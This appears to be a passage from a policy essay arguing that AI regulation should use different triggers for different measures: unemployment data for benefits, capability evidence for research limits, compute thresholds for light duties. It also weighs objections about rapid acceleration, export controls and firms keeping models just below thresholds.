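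Much of the difficulty disappears if each policy has a trigger suited to its purpose. A laid-off clerk needs an income whatever caused the layoff, so unemployment figures are a good trigger for benefits even if officials don't know the cause. They are a poor trigger for restricting AI research, because that decision depends on what the systems can do, and a government needs evidence from inside the laboratories to judge that. Duties that impose little burden, such as notifying a regulator, can follow from a crude early sign like the amount of computation.

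Anthropic accepts a version of this in its own policy, suggesting that thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure could trigger milder precautions. Under such a scheme, officials could extend benefits in one state while inspectors examined a model in another, without either group having to decide whether the singularity had begun.

Supporters of a ban object that graduated triggers assume regulators will have time to act at each threshold. If AI research accelerated sharply within a few months, a company could pass several thresholds before a regulator finished reviewing the lowest. A mandatory wait between models reduces this danger only if companies obey it.

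InfoCom reports that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow the United States and let China catch up. Amodei proposes tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so that American companies can go more slowly without losing their lead. A domestic safety trigger would then depend on export controls that may fail. A country could still extend unemployment benefits without waiting for its rivals, but a limit on AI research works much better if they adopt it too.

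Separate triggers also give companies and agencies more boundaries to argue over. A firm could keep a model just below the capability threshold while its customers used it to replace thousands of workers. The labour ministry and the AI regulator could then each regard the problem as the other's. Giving both agencies the same data would help, but someone would still need the authority to act on harms that neither trigger covers.
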